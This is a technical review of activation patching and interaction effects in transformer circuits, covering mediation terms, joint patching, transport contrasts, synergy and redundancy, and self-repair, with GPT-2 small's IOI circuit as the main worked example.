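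The PIE is the change in the score along the δM side that starts from the corrupted run. The NIE is the change along the opposite side. If Ψ is affine over the parallelogram (a linear function plus a constant), its slope in the direction δM is the same everywhere, so the two changes are equal and INT is zero. If Ψ curves, the slope along δM can change as one moves along δB. The rate of that change is a second derivative, and integrating it over the whole parallelogram gives INT exactly:

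INT = ∫∫ δMᵀ ∇²Ψ(z) δB ds dt

Here s and t run from 0 to 1 along the two sides, z is the corresponding point of the parallelogram, and ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives. Replacing the curvature at each point with its largest value gives the bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ(z)‖

In the product example, both sides have length 1 and the curvature is 1, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual interaction. The bound requires Ψ to be smooth, which it is in GPT-2 because the attention weights, normalisation and MLP activation function all have continuous second derivatives.

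The interaction must therefore be small if the component changes little between the two prompts, if the bypass changes little, or if the later computation is nearly affine over the relevant range. Curvature contributes to the interaction only when it makes the effect of one change depend on the other. For example, a score of M² + N² is curved, but M's effect on it doesn't depend on N, so INT is zero. The bound can be far above the true value if Ψ bends sharply at a single point of the parallelogram.

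Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the dependence on distance with six heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. As they moved a head's patched value gradually away from its clean one, the interaction grew about linearly in every case. They also ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B by NIE and by PIE on several tasks, using exact patching, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gives these figures:

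| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Correlation of NIE and PIE ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | The two names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The profession changes | 0.826 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year now ends in 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

The two IOI rows are the most informative because they use the same model and task and differ only in the corrupted prompt. Changing that prompt lowers the agreement between the two rankings from 0.919 to 0.509. A head's interaction therefore depends on the head, the network and the corrupted prompt the experimenter chooses.

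Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts, which is consistent with the bound. For the swapped names, there is a second explanation unrelated to curvature. The corrupted prompt is itself a valid IOI prompt whose right answer is the other name, so denoising on such a pair is the same experiment as noising on the reversed pair, with the sign of the score flipped. If each prompt serves equally often as the clean one, the average NIE must equal the average PIE, and the average INT must be zero, however strongly the components interact on individual prompts. Consistent with this, the interaction terms for swapped names averaged close to zero but varied more from prompt to prompt than the PIEs did. A high correlation on mirrored prompts is therefore weak evidence that effects add up on any one of them, and the same is probably true of the singular and plural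 prompts.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) examined gender bias in several versions of GPT-2 and found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which the paper calls surprising for a nonlinear model. It also found some components that amplified one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-additivity to the prompts, since changing one profession to another changes the activations only slightly. If they are right, the result does not justify adding up effects in the same models when the prompts are less similar.

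### Why compiled transformers show almost no interaction

Researchers like to test circuit-finding methods on networks whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that produces such networks by translating short human-written programs directly into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 compiled programs and found that it was below 0.00001 in absolute value in 99 of them.

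How Tracr lays out a model explains most of this. It gives every variable in the program its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and reserves that subspace in every layer. It also leaves out layer normalisation, which in an ordinary transformer makes the scale of each contribution depend on all the others. As a result, two variables can affect each other only where the program explicitly combines them.

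One of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP writes a 1 for each x into a dedicated dimension, and an attention head averages that dimension over those tokens. The head ignores the token embeddings that bypass the MLP, so changing them at that point alters neither the output nor the MLP's effect on it.

Compiled models can still have interactions. In Lindner and colleagues' sorting program, an MLP computes the position each number should move to, and a later attention head moves the numbers there. The clean input could be "2 1" and the corrupted input "1 2", with a score of 1 if the model puts 1 first and 0 otherwise. The model scores 1 on both inputs. But if the MLP's output comes from one input and the numbers from the other, the head moves each number to the wrong place, and the score is 0. The scores of the four runs are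 1, 0, 0 and 1, so INT is 2. The 30 programs with measurable interactions may well contain similar steps.

A piecewise affine function, which is made of flat pieces joined at creases, can still have an interaction. The maximum of two numbers is piecewise affine, and its interaction in the example above was −1 because the four runs lie on both sides of the crease. In the first version of their paper, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argued that compiled models have no interaction because they are piecewise affine. Their revised theorem requires the effects of M and its bypass to be additive over the whole parallelogram.

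A circuit-finding method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on compiled models and fail on trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) had already objected in *InterpBench* that compiled models are unrealistic, because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. Their benchmark contains transformers trained to follow Tracr circuits, with weights distributed much more like those of ordinary models. The figure of 99 out of 129 is for the compiled programs, so it does not show that effects add up in these trained versions.

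### Heads in the IOI circuit

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit shows how far the two measures can diverge in a trained model. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, and the values are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
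| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head L9H9 copies the right name into the output. Inserting its clean output into a run on a corrupted prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575 (its PIE), more than for any of the other 143 heads. Corrupting L9H9 in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294 (its NIE), which ranks twelfth. L9H6 ranks second by PIE but 142nd by NIE. Corrupting L9H6 improves the model's performance slightly, because later components, including backup heads, respond to the change.

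The heads that detect the repeated name have the opposite pattern. L8H6 ranks first by NIE and 133rd by PIE. It steers the name movers away from "John", which cannot help on the corrupted prompt because neither "Mary" nor "John" is there to copy. Like the head that copies "Nobel", it matters only when other information is also present. The same is true of the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Ranking heads only by denoising these prompts would therefore miss most of the early circuit, while ranking them only by noising would undervalue the head that most directly writes the answer.

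The sign of INT alone doesn't identify a gate. L10H7 has a positive INT, as an AND gate would, but it lowers the score in both contexts and lowers it less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. The PIE also varies so much across prompts that, for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its average.

### From single components to sets

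Circuits are sets of components, so researchers also need to know what happens when several change at once. Write E(S) for the drop in the score when an experimenter noises every component in the set S together. For two components,

E(A, B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

where xINT is a cross-component interaction. For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect is the sum of the single NIEs plus one xINT term for every subset of two or more components:

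E(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the components M in C, and the second over the subsets T. Replacing each NIE with PIE + INT splits the total further into pure effects, each component's interaction with its bypass, and the interactions among the patched components.

Measuring every pair of components can still miss interactions among larger groups. Suppose three components each hold a copy of some information and one copy is sufficient. Removing any one or two of them does not affect the behaviour, so every individual effect and pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three destroys the behaviour, and the whole loss is a three-way interaction. A set of k components has 2ᵏ − k − 1 interaction terms. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that is about 67 million, too many to measure separately even in GPT-2 small.

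For a pair of components, xINT has the opposite sign to INT, so it is positive when a component matters more with the other removed than with the other working. If the two are joined by an OR, removing either one alone has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so xINT is +1. If they are joined by an AND, removing either one alone has an effect of 1 and so does removing both, so xINT is −1.

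Both positive and negative interactions occur in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mean-ablated the first four MLPs in pairs. Removing MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. The two apparently have overlapping functions. MLP0 interacted negatively with each of the next three MLPs (between −0.286 and −0.391), as expected in a chain, because removing MLP0 already deprives the later MLPs of part of their input.

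In the IOI circuit, the signs of the interactions agree well with the wiring that Wang and colleagues described. Each of the four S-Inhibition heads has a negative interaction with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply its information. All eight interactions between S-Inhibition heads and negative name movers are positive, and the largest is 0.630, between L8H6 and L10H7. These two heads also act as a chain, because L10H7 has less effect without input from L8H6. Removing L10H7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.249, but by only 0.619 once L8H6 is gone. The interaction is positive only because L10H7 lowers the logit difference, not because the two heads do the same job, as in an OR.

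The same ambiguity affects work on other kinds of model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed groups of three features from a model of gene activity in individual cells and measured 5,000 effects on other features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of cases, about equal to it in 5.8% and larger in 0.14%. The paper interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no mechanisms that need several features at once. The effects clearly do not add up, but the figures don't support that interpretation. Removing interchangeable copies together should have a larger effect than the sum of removing each separately, as Gong and colleagues found for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small (1.30 jointly, against 0.67 for the sum). An AND or a chain produces a joint effect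 below the sum, because removing any one component already does most of the damage.

### Removing the circuit and removing every head

In the IOI experiments, additivity fails most clearly for the circuit as a whole. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the circuit's 26 heads together, then the model's other 118 heads, and then all 144.

| Heads removed | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
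| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The first two drops add up to 6.19, and the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model is −2.52 (−2.51 from the rounded figures). Removing every head does less damage than removing only the heads that supposedly perform the task.

With every head corrupted, the final token receives no usable information about Mary and John, so the model should favour neither name. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model, so a drop of 3.68 brings it to about zero. A drop of 4.75 takes it below zero, which means that the 118 remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit isn't there to counteract them.

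Those 118 heads therefore contribute 1.44 when the circuit is intact and −1.07 when it is removed. The circuit contributes 4.75 with the other heads present and 2.24 without them. Anyone asking how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for has to specify which comparison they mean.

### Should researchers eliminate interactions?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against looking for a measure that leaves out the interaction. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who wrote in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statisticians often regard interaction terms as a nuisance, although they can carry important information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older ones. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference,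 which was the most useful finding.

They are right that no single number avoids the problem. The PIE contains no interaction term, but it misses the early IOI heads, which the model needs. Another option is to hold later components at their usual values so that they cannot respond to a patch. The follow-up paper, *Slaying the Hydra*, tried this as part of a method for ranking heads. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed made the rankings worse on every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it helped to find heads specific to one task but made the results on the other measures worse.

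Interpreting the interactions is harder than measuring them. The signs made sense in the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand what each group of heads does, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that other models may not have such tidy groups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) argues that a single signed number cannot adequately describe the interaction between even two components, and divides it into synergy (the two work only together) and redundancy (either can replace the other). Among ten IOI heads in GPT-2, the interaction between induction and S-Inhibition heads was almost pure synergy (0.383, against 0.003 for redundancy), while that between duplicate-token and induction heads was pure redundancy (0.226, against 0 for synergy). This matches the known circuit, in which duplicate-token and induction heads supply similar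 information by different routes. But INT also changes with the corrupted prompt, so interactions in an unfamiliar circuit are better used to suggest hypotheses than to settle them.

Not every pair of components interacts strongly. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, found that a name mover's effect in GPT-2 small changed by only a few percent when they altered an S-Inhibition head but held the name mover's output fixed. The strong coupling between these heads seems to come from what the S-Inhibition head passes to the name mover, and much less from how later components combine their outputs.

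A researcher who only wants a list of heads to investigate loses little by ignoring interactions. *Slaying the Hydra* compared its interaction-aware method with plain one-at-a-time noising on 15 combinations of model and task, with one fixed setting per model. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, the interaction-aware method scored 0.65 against 0.64 for how much damage removing the top-ranked heads did, 0.59 against 0.59 for output faithfulness, and 0.48 against 0.47 for affecting only the intended task. Tuning the method to each task raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54. Predicting what happens when several heads change together does require accounting for interactions, since in GPT-2 small the sum of the two separate knockouts overstates the effect of the joint one by more than two thirds.

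## How can one test whether a component's effect survives a change elsewhere?

Suppose that patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. Anyone who uses this number to predict the result of editing the circuit assumes that the effect will stay the same after a head earlier in the model is changed. Kadu and colleagues show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this assumption, however many replacement values the researcher tries.

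Adding up the effects of separate ablations can greatly underestimate their joint effect. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examined two rows of weights in one MLP layer of DNABERT-2, a language model trained on DNA. Ablating one row raised the model's loss by 0.0218 and ablating the other raised it by 0.0064, but ablating both raised it by about 2.04. The interaction, which is the increase beyond the sum of the separate effects, fell from 2.01 to 0.053 when the rows were only partly suppressed, so partial suppression alone would have missed nearly all of it.

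### Two lines in a plane

Let A be the upstream component and B the downstream one, and let the numbers a and b summarise their respective outputs. Each run of the model is then a point (a, b) in the plane, with the clean run at (a₀, b₀).

Patching B leaves A at its clean value, so the points all lie on the vertical line a = a₀. Patching A lets B recompute, so if the connection from A to B is affine, the points lie on a sloping line, b = ma + c, which also passes through the clean point. Patching one site at a time therefore reaches only points on these two lines.

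Now take any formula that fits all the single-site results and add a multiple of

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first factor is zero on the vertical line and the second is zero on the sloping one. The new formula therefore fits the single-site results equally well but can give very different predictions elsewhere in the plane.

For example, suppose the clean point is (0, 0), the sloping line is b = a, and the score Y is given by either Y = b or Y = b + a(b − a). Under both formulas, raising b from 0 to 1 while A is clean adds 1 to the score. The same increase always adds 1 under the first formula, but under the second it adds 2 when a = 1 and nothing when a = −1. Single-site experiments cannot distinguish the two formulas, because they give the same score whenever a = 0 or b = a.

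Kadu and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the experiment's blind space. It depends on the states the experiment reaches and the kinds of formula the researcher considers, but not on the scores, so the researcher can work it out from the recorded activations before looking at any results.

### How the connection affects what can hide

If the formulas are polynomials, an undetectable term has to be zero at every point on both lines. With an affine connection, a term of degree 2, such as g, can meet this condition. If B depends on A through a normalisation step, the sloping line becomes a curve whose polynomial equation has degree 4. The simplest undetectable term is then that polynomial multiplied by (a − a₀), which has degree 5. If the connection is a softmax (the function that turns a head's matches into attention weights) or a sigmoid gate, no polynomial term is zero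 along the whole curve, so any such term can be detected.

For affine connections, one can count the coefficients that single-site patching misses. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. Patching one site at a time varies the input along one line per site, and the polynomial has only four coefficients along each line. The two lines share the clean point, so together they fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 coefficients and leave 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, single-site patching fixes 16 of the 56 coefficients and leaves 71.4% undetermined. Joint patching, which replaces several outputs in the same run, can fix them all if it covers every combination of four values per site, but each additional site multiplies the number of runs by four.

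These exact results apply to idealised connections. Kadu and colleagues also analysed 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The recomputed outputs scattered around the fitted line, and single-site patching gave at least some evidence of every cubic difference, though this evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the term g, fitted to that run's own connection, was more than ten times larger on jointly patched states than on single-site ones. In 180 runs, this ratio was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

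This shows how easy such an interaction would be to detect, but not that the models contain one. The runs also share prompts and tasks, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after looking at the data.

Comparisons between single-site and joint patching are easy to get wrong when the two designs cover different ranges of values. Kadu and colleagues' single-site patches included values beyond both the clean and the replacement output, but their first set of joint patches did not. With these patches, joint patching seemed to constrain some difference less well than single-site patching in 105 of the 185 runs. After they gave both designs the same range, this happened in only nine.

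### The four-point transport contrast

Kadu and colleagues' direct test needs no assumption about the form of the interaction. Choose a replacement output u for A and a replacement output v for B, and write 0 for a component's clean output (not for zero ablation). Then measure the score in four runs:

1. Y(0, 0), with both outputs clean
2. Y(0, v), with only B's output replaced
3. Y(u, 0), with A's output replaced and B held at its clean output
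4. Y(u, v), with both outputs replaced

The transport contrast is the difference between B's effect after A has changed and its effect before:

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

If T is zero, B's effect has carried over exactly. The formula has the same form as INT, but it compares two chosen components rather than one component and its bypass. Single-site patching supplies the first two runs but not the third or fourth. The third is missing because B recomputes when A is patched alone.

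Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, pairing each of the four S-Inhibition heads (as A) with each of the three name movers (as B). They ran each pair on three prompts, with 256 combinations of replacement outputs per prompt. In the median run, the typical size of T (its root mean square) was 2.62% of the name mover's own typical effect, which would be an error of about 0.013 for an effect of 0.5. Single combinations could be further off, and the median across runs of the largest contrast was 17.4% of the typical effect.

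They then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. T had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect over all the replacement values tested. All eight templates met both criteria. The first was easy to meet, since the original result was only 0.007 logits. The second is less strict than it appears, because the full range in the first experiment was about 6.5 times the typical effect. If that ratio also held for the new prompts, the template results of 0.52% to 0.88% of the full range would be roughly 3% to 6% of a typical effect.

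The replication also included a control, which used four early heads with no known role in the task in place of the S-Inhibition heads, to test whether T was larger for the circuit's own heads. T exceeded ten times the numerical noise in all 281 usable runs for the circuit but in only 111 of 268 for the controls, too few for the comparison Kadu and colleagues had planned. Even a clear difference might have come from depth, because the control heads were in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Kadu and colleagues describe the whole result as exploratory because their plan required every criterion to pass. The unresolved comparison doesn't undermine the finding that T was small, but it leaves open whether the circuit's heads interact unusually strongly.

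The additional runs were also hard to replace with a better analysis of the old ones. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to the single-site data and used it to predict T. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always guessing zero.

### When the downstream head recomputes

The name mover's output was fixed in every one of these runs, so the test excludes the S-Inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend. If an upstream edit changes B's output from its clean value to r, then a researcher who patches B afterwards is replacing r. The effect of that patch is

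Y(u, v) − Y(u, r) = [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)] + T + [Y(u, 0) − Y(u, r)]

The first bracket is the originally measured effect, and the last is the part of the upstream edit's effect that comes from B recomputing. Measuring the last bracket takes only one more run, Y(u, r), which is the ordinary patch of A alone.

For name movers, the last bracket probably matters much more than T. Vaidyanathan and colleagues knocked out heads in pairs, letting later heads recompute, and found such a change for a negative name mover, whose effect halved when they removed one S-Inhibition head. The 0.5 can therefore be right for a fixed change in a head's output but wrong for the head itself.

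### Testing every subset of ten heads

The interaction between two components can also depend on a third. If the group is small enough, an experimenter can test every combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with each head either working or mean-ablated.

Switching on one head changes the logit difference by an amount that depends on which of the other nine are working. The paper records this gain with the other nine ablated, and also finds the smallest and largest gains over all 512 combinations of the others. It defines three parts:

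- unique = smallest gain
- redundant = gain alone − smallest gain
- synergistic = largest gain − gain alone

Together they add up to the largest gain. Five of the heads illustrate the range of results:

| Head | Group | Gain alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | 0.783 |
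| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.191 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 1.815 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | 0.441 |

A negative unique part means that the head makes the answer worse in at least one combination. L9H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in its worst combination.

The paper describes L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 as nearly invisible to single-head patching. That is fair for L9H9 and L4H11 by the paper's own measure, which switches on one head while the other nine stay ablated. But L10H0 has a sizeable effect alone, in the wrong direction.

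L9H9 also had the highest PIE of all 144 heads in the earlier experiment, so it is easy to find with other kinds of single-head patching. The results probably differ because denoising inserts an output that L9H9 computed on the clean prompt, with the S-Inhibition heads working. Here L9H9 computes its output while those heads are ablated, so they cannot steer it away from the wrong name.

### Synergy and redundancy in the same pair

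The paper calculates a four-run interaction for each pair of heads in all 256 combinations of the other eight. The largest positive value is the pair's synergy and the size of the most negative value is its redundancy, so a pair can have both.

Parity, the paper's main theoretical example, shows how a single average can hide interactions between heads. Suppose the score is 1 when an odd number of three heads are working and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the first two heads is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on. The average is zero, even though each head's effect depends entirely on the others.

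The twelve pairs of S-Inhibition heads and name movers that Kadu and colleagues tested all come from these ten heads. The pairs' average synergy is 0.203 and their average redundancy is 0.166, so the heads in a pair help each other in some contexts and partly replace each other in others. Both averages are far above the typical contrast of 0.007 logits in Kadu and colleagues' experiment. Recomputation probably explains part of the gap, but the measures also differ, since synergy and redundancy are the most extreme values over 256 contexts.

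The results also depend on which heads are included. In the ten-head experiment, the only pair of a duplicate-token head and an induction head was purely redundant. In the paper's extended analysis of 26 heads, the 12 such pairs had an average synergy of 0.198 and an average redundancy of 0.244. Pairs of S-Inhibition heads went from mostly synergistic (synergy 0.200, redundancy 0.039) to nearly balanced (synergy 0.148, redundancy 0.158). The labels "synergistic" and "redundant" therefore describe heads within a particular group, and a researcher who adds more heads may have to revise them.

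### Joint patching with more components

Each additional head doubles the number of subsets, so larger studies have to test a selection. *Structure is not mechanism* fitted formulas to the effects of joint interventions on ten rows of DNABERT-2, then used them to predict the effects of combinations left out of the fit. A formula with a term for each of the 45 pairs predicted these effects substantially better than a flexible additive formula did. The largest term was for the two rows whose joint ablation had been so damaging.

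*Slaying the Hydra* uses joint patching to rank heads. Its algorithm draws sets of heads, patches each set together, and becomes more likely to choose heads from sets with large effects. The sets start large, which can expose effects that appear only when several heads change at once, then shrink to help distinguish individual heads. In GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, starting with large sets and shrinking them worked better than training on single heads throughout. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, the algorithm took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately.

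The ranking shows which heads matter in combination, but not how much a particular edit changes one head's effect. To find that out, one has to measure the effect again with the edit in place. Gong and colleagues do this systematically in conditional co-ablation, where they remove a circuit's primary heads and look for others whose effects have grown.

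## What happens when other components make up for a missing one?

Removing a component often does less damage than its contribution to the answer would suggest, because the rest of the network partly compensates. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens mainly when later components change their output or normalisation scales up what remains.

### Rescaling and changed outputs

Rescaling can occur without any other component changing its output. Suppose two components write 3 and 4 into separate dimensions of an otherwise empty residual stream, and normalisation is simplified to dividing the vector by its length. The length is 5, so the final layer receives (0.6, 0.8). Without the first component, the vector is (0, 4) and its length is 4, so the final layer receives (0, 1). The second component still writes 4, but its normalised value has risen from 0.8 to 1.0.

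Suppose the right answer's logit is the sum of two components' contributions, 0.6 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so it starts at 1.4. We would expect removing the first component to leave 0.8. It leaves 1.0 instead, because rescaling makes up a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula for a head with only the final normalisation after it:

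change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Normalisation divides by S before the removal and by S′ after it. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the right answer's logit without passing through later components. In the example, S/S′ is 5/4, so the change is 0.25 × 1.4 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −0.4.

Rescaling makes up for a lost component only if removing it shortens the vector. Removal usually does, probably because a useful head tends to write in the same direction as other components. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the vector got shorter in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been contributing to that logit. The amount of self-repair therefore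 depends partly on what value replaces the head's output.

When later components change what they write, they may take over the missing component's job, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. They may also stop cancelling part of its effect. Suppose one component adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It has the same effect on the logit as a backup, although no component has taken over the missing one's job.

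### From the IOI circuit to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in 2022 while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers. They knocked out the three they had found all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, heads that had previously made small direct contributions were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less, and one of them, L10H7, now increased it.

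They labelled as backups the eight newly important heads that were outside the circuit's other groups and had a direct effect above a 2% threshold, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in what they attend to and write.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that compensation also happens without dropout. They gave factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time. In their examples, the direct contribution of a later attention layer grew, while those of most other attention layers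 hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which had been lowering the answer's logit, now lowered it less.

The Hydra effect is named after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when someone cut one off, but the model only partly compensated for a removed layer. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer changed the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. If removals mainly broke later components, the change would usually be larger than the direct effect.

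Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training text. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families.

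Compensation for a removed head was partial on average and very uneven. For the same head, the rest of the network could restore almost none of the lost direct effect on one token and more than all of it on another. Rescaling restored about 30% of a removed head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda regard this figure as a rough indication because such ratios are so erratic.

A few neurons often did much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP, which has 11,008 neurons, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair, so that head had no fixed set of backup neurons.

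Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. This may be true on average, but it isn't for a name mover such as L9H6, which ranks 142nd of 144 heads by noising.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find heads that become important only after others have gone. They first prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head. In their example, the model's logits are

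z = base + [q + (1 − q)b] · w

Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, b be the backup head's activation, and w be the change in the logits that either can supply. When q = 1, the total contribution to the logits is w whatever b is, so removing the backup or slightly changing its activation has no effect. The same is true of an irrelevant head. If the backup and the irrelevant head both have an activation of 1, no score based only on each head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect can distinguish them. When q = 0, the contribution is wb, so removing a backup with an activation of 1 reduces it by w.

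Their method therefore measures every candidate head u twice, once with the primary set S in place and once without it:

score(u) = E(removing u after S) − E(removing u alone)

E is the size of the change in the model's whole output. If v(i) is the change in token i's logit and p(i) is that token's probability in the intact model, then

E = Σ p(i) · (v(i) − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change weighted by p. Subtracting v̄ is necessary because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gong and colleagues average E over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and one that matters more without S scores above zero. The comparison captures all of a candidate's interactions with S together, without measuring each one.

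On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they took the three name movers as S and used zero ablation. The intact model's average logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Either group looks nearly dispensable when removed alone, and the separate effects within each group add up fairly well. Only removing both groups shows how much the model relies on having at least one of them.

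Removing the name movers eliminates a direct contribution of 2.52. The eight official backups replace 1.11 of this, as their contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads replace slightly more, 1.17, as their contribution goes from −0.77 to +0.39. Those heads include the negative name movers, so much of their compensation is probably anti-erasure.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 remaining heads by their score and checked where the eight backups fell. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. The top of the list is less impressive, as only four of the first eight heads were known backups.

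To test whether the result only reflected damage to the model, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much removing them harmed the task and in how much it changed the output. Using these sets as S gave an average AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either. When they froze the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept 81% of their growth.

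They also tested whether the backups' response contributes to the repair. With the name movers removed, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by another 0.57. Doing the same to the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90. For eight random heads the drop was 0.27, though this figure varied widely between runs.

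The backups are easier to find in the intact model than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention from the final token to "Mary" gives 0.96. The proof doesn't rule out either method, because the first compares heads with one another and the second uses knowledge of the task. Conditional co-ablation has the advantage of measuring a change in causal effect, which matters because a head can fire alongside the name movers without replacing them.

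The tests on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, give weaker support. No one has identified the true backups in these models, so Gong and colleagues used sequences of random tokens that repeat once. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by their method, then measured the drop in the log-probability of the repeated tokens. In all eight models, the drop was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

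However, the method beat choosing each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models. A standard gradient method applied to the intact models did slightly better on average than this method (6.86 times the random drop, against 6.70, weighting model families equally). These results show that the method finds heads that matter for the task in other models, but they don't show that it is especially good at finding backups there.

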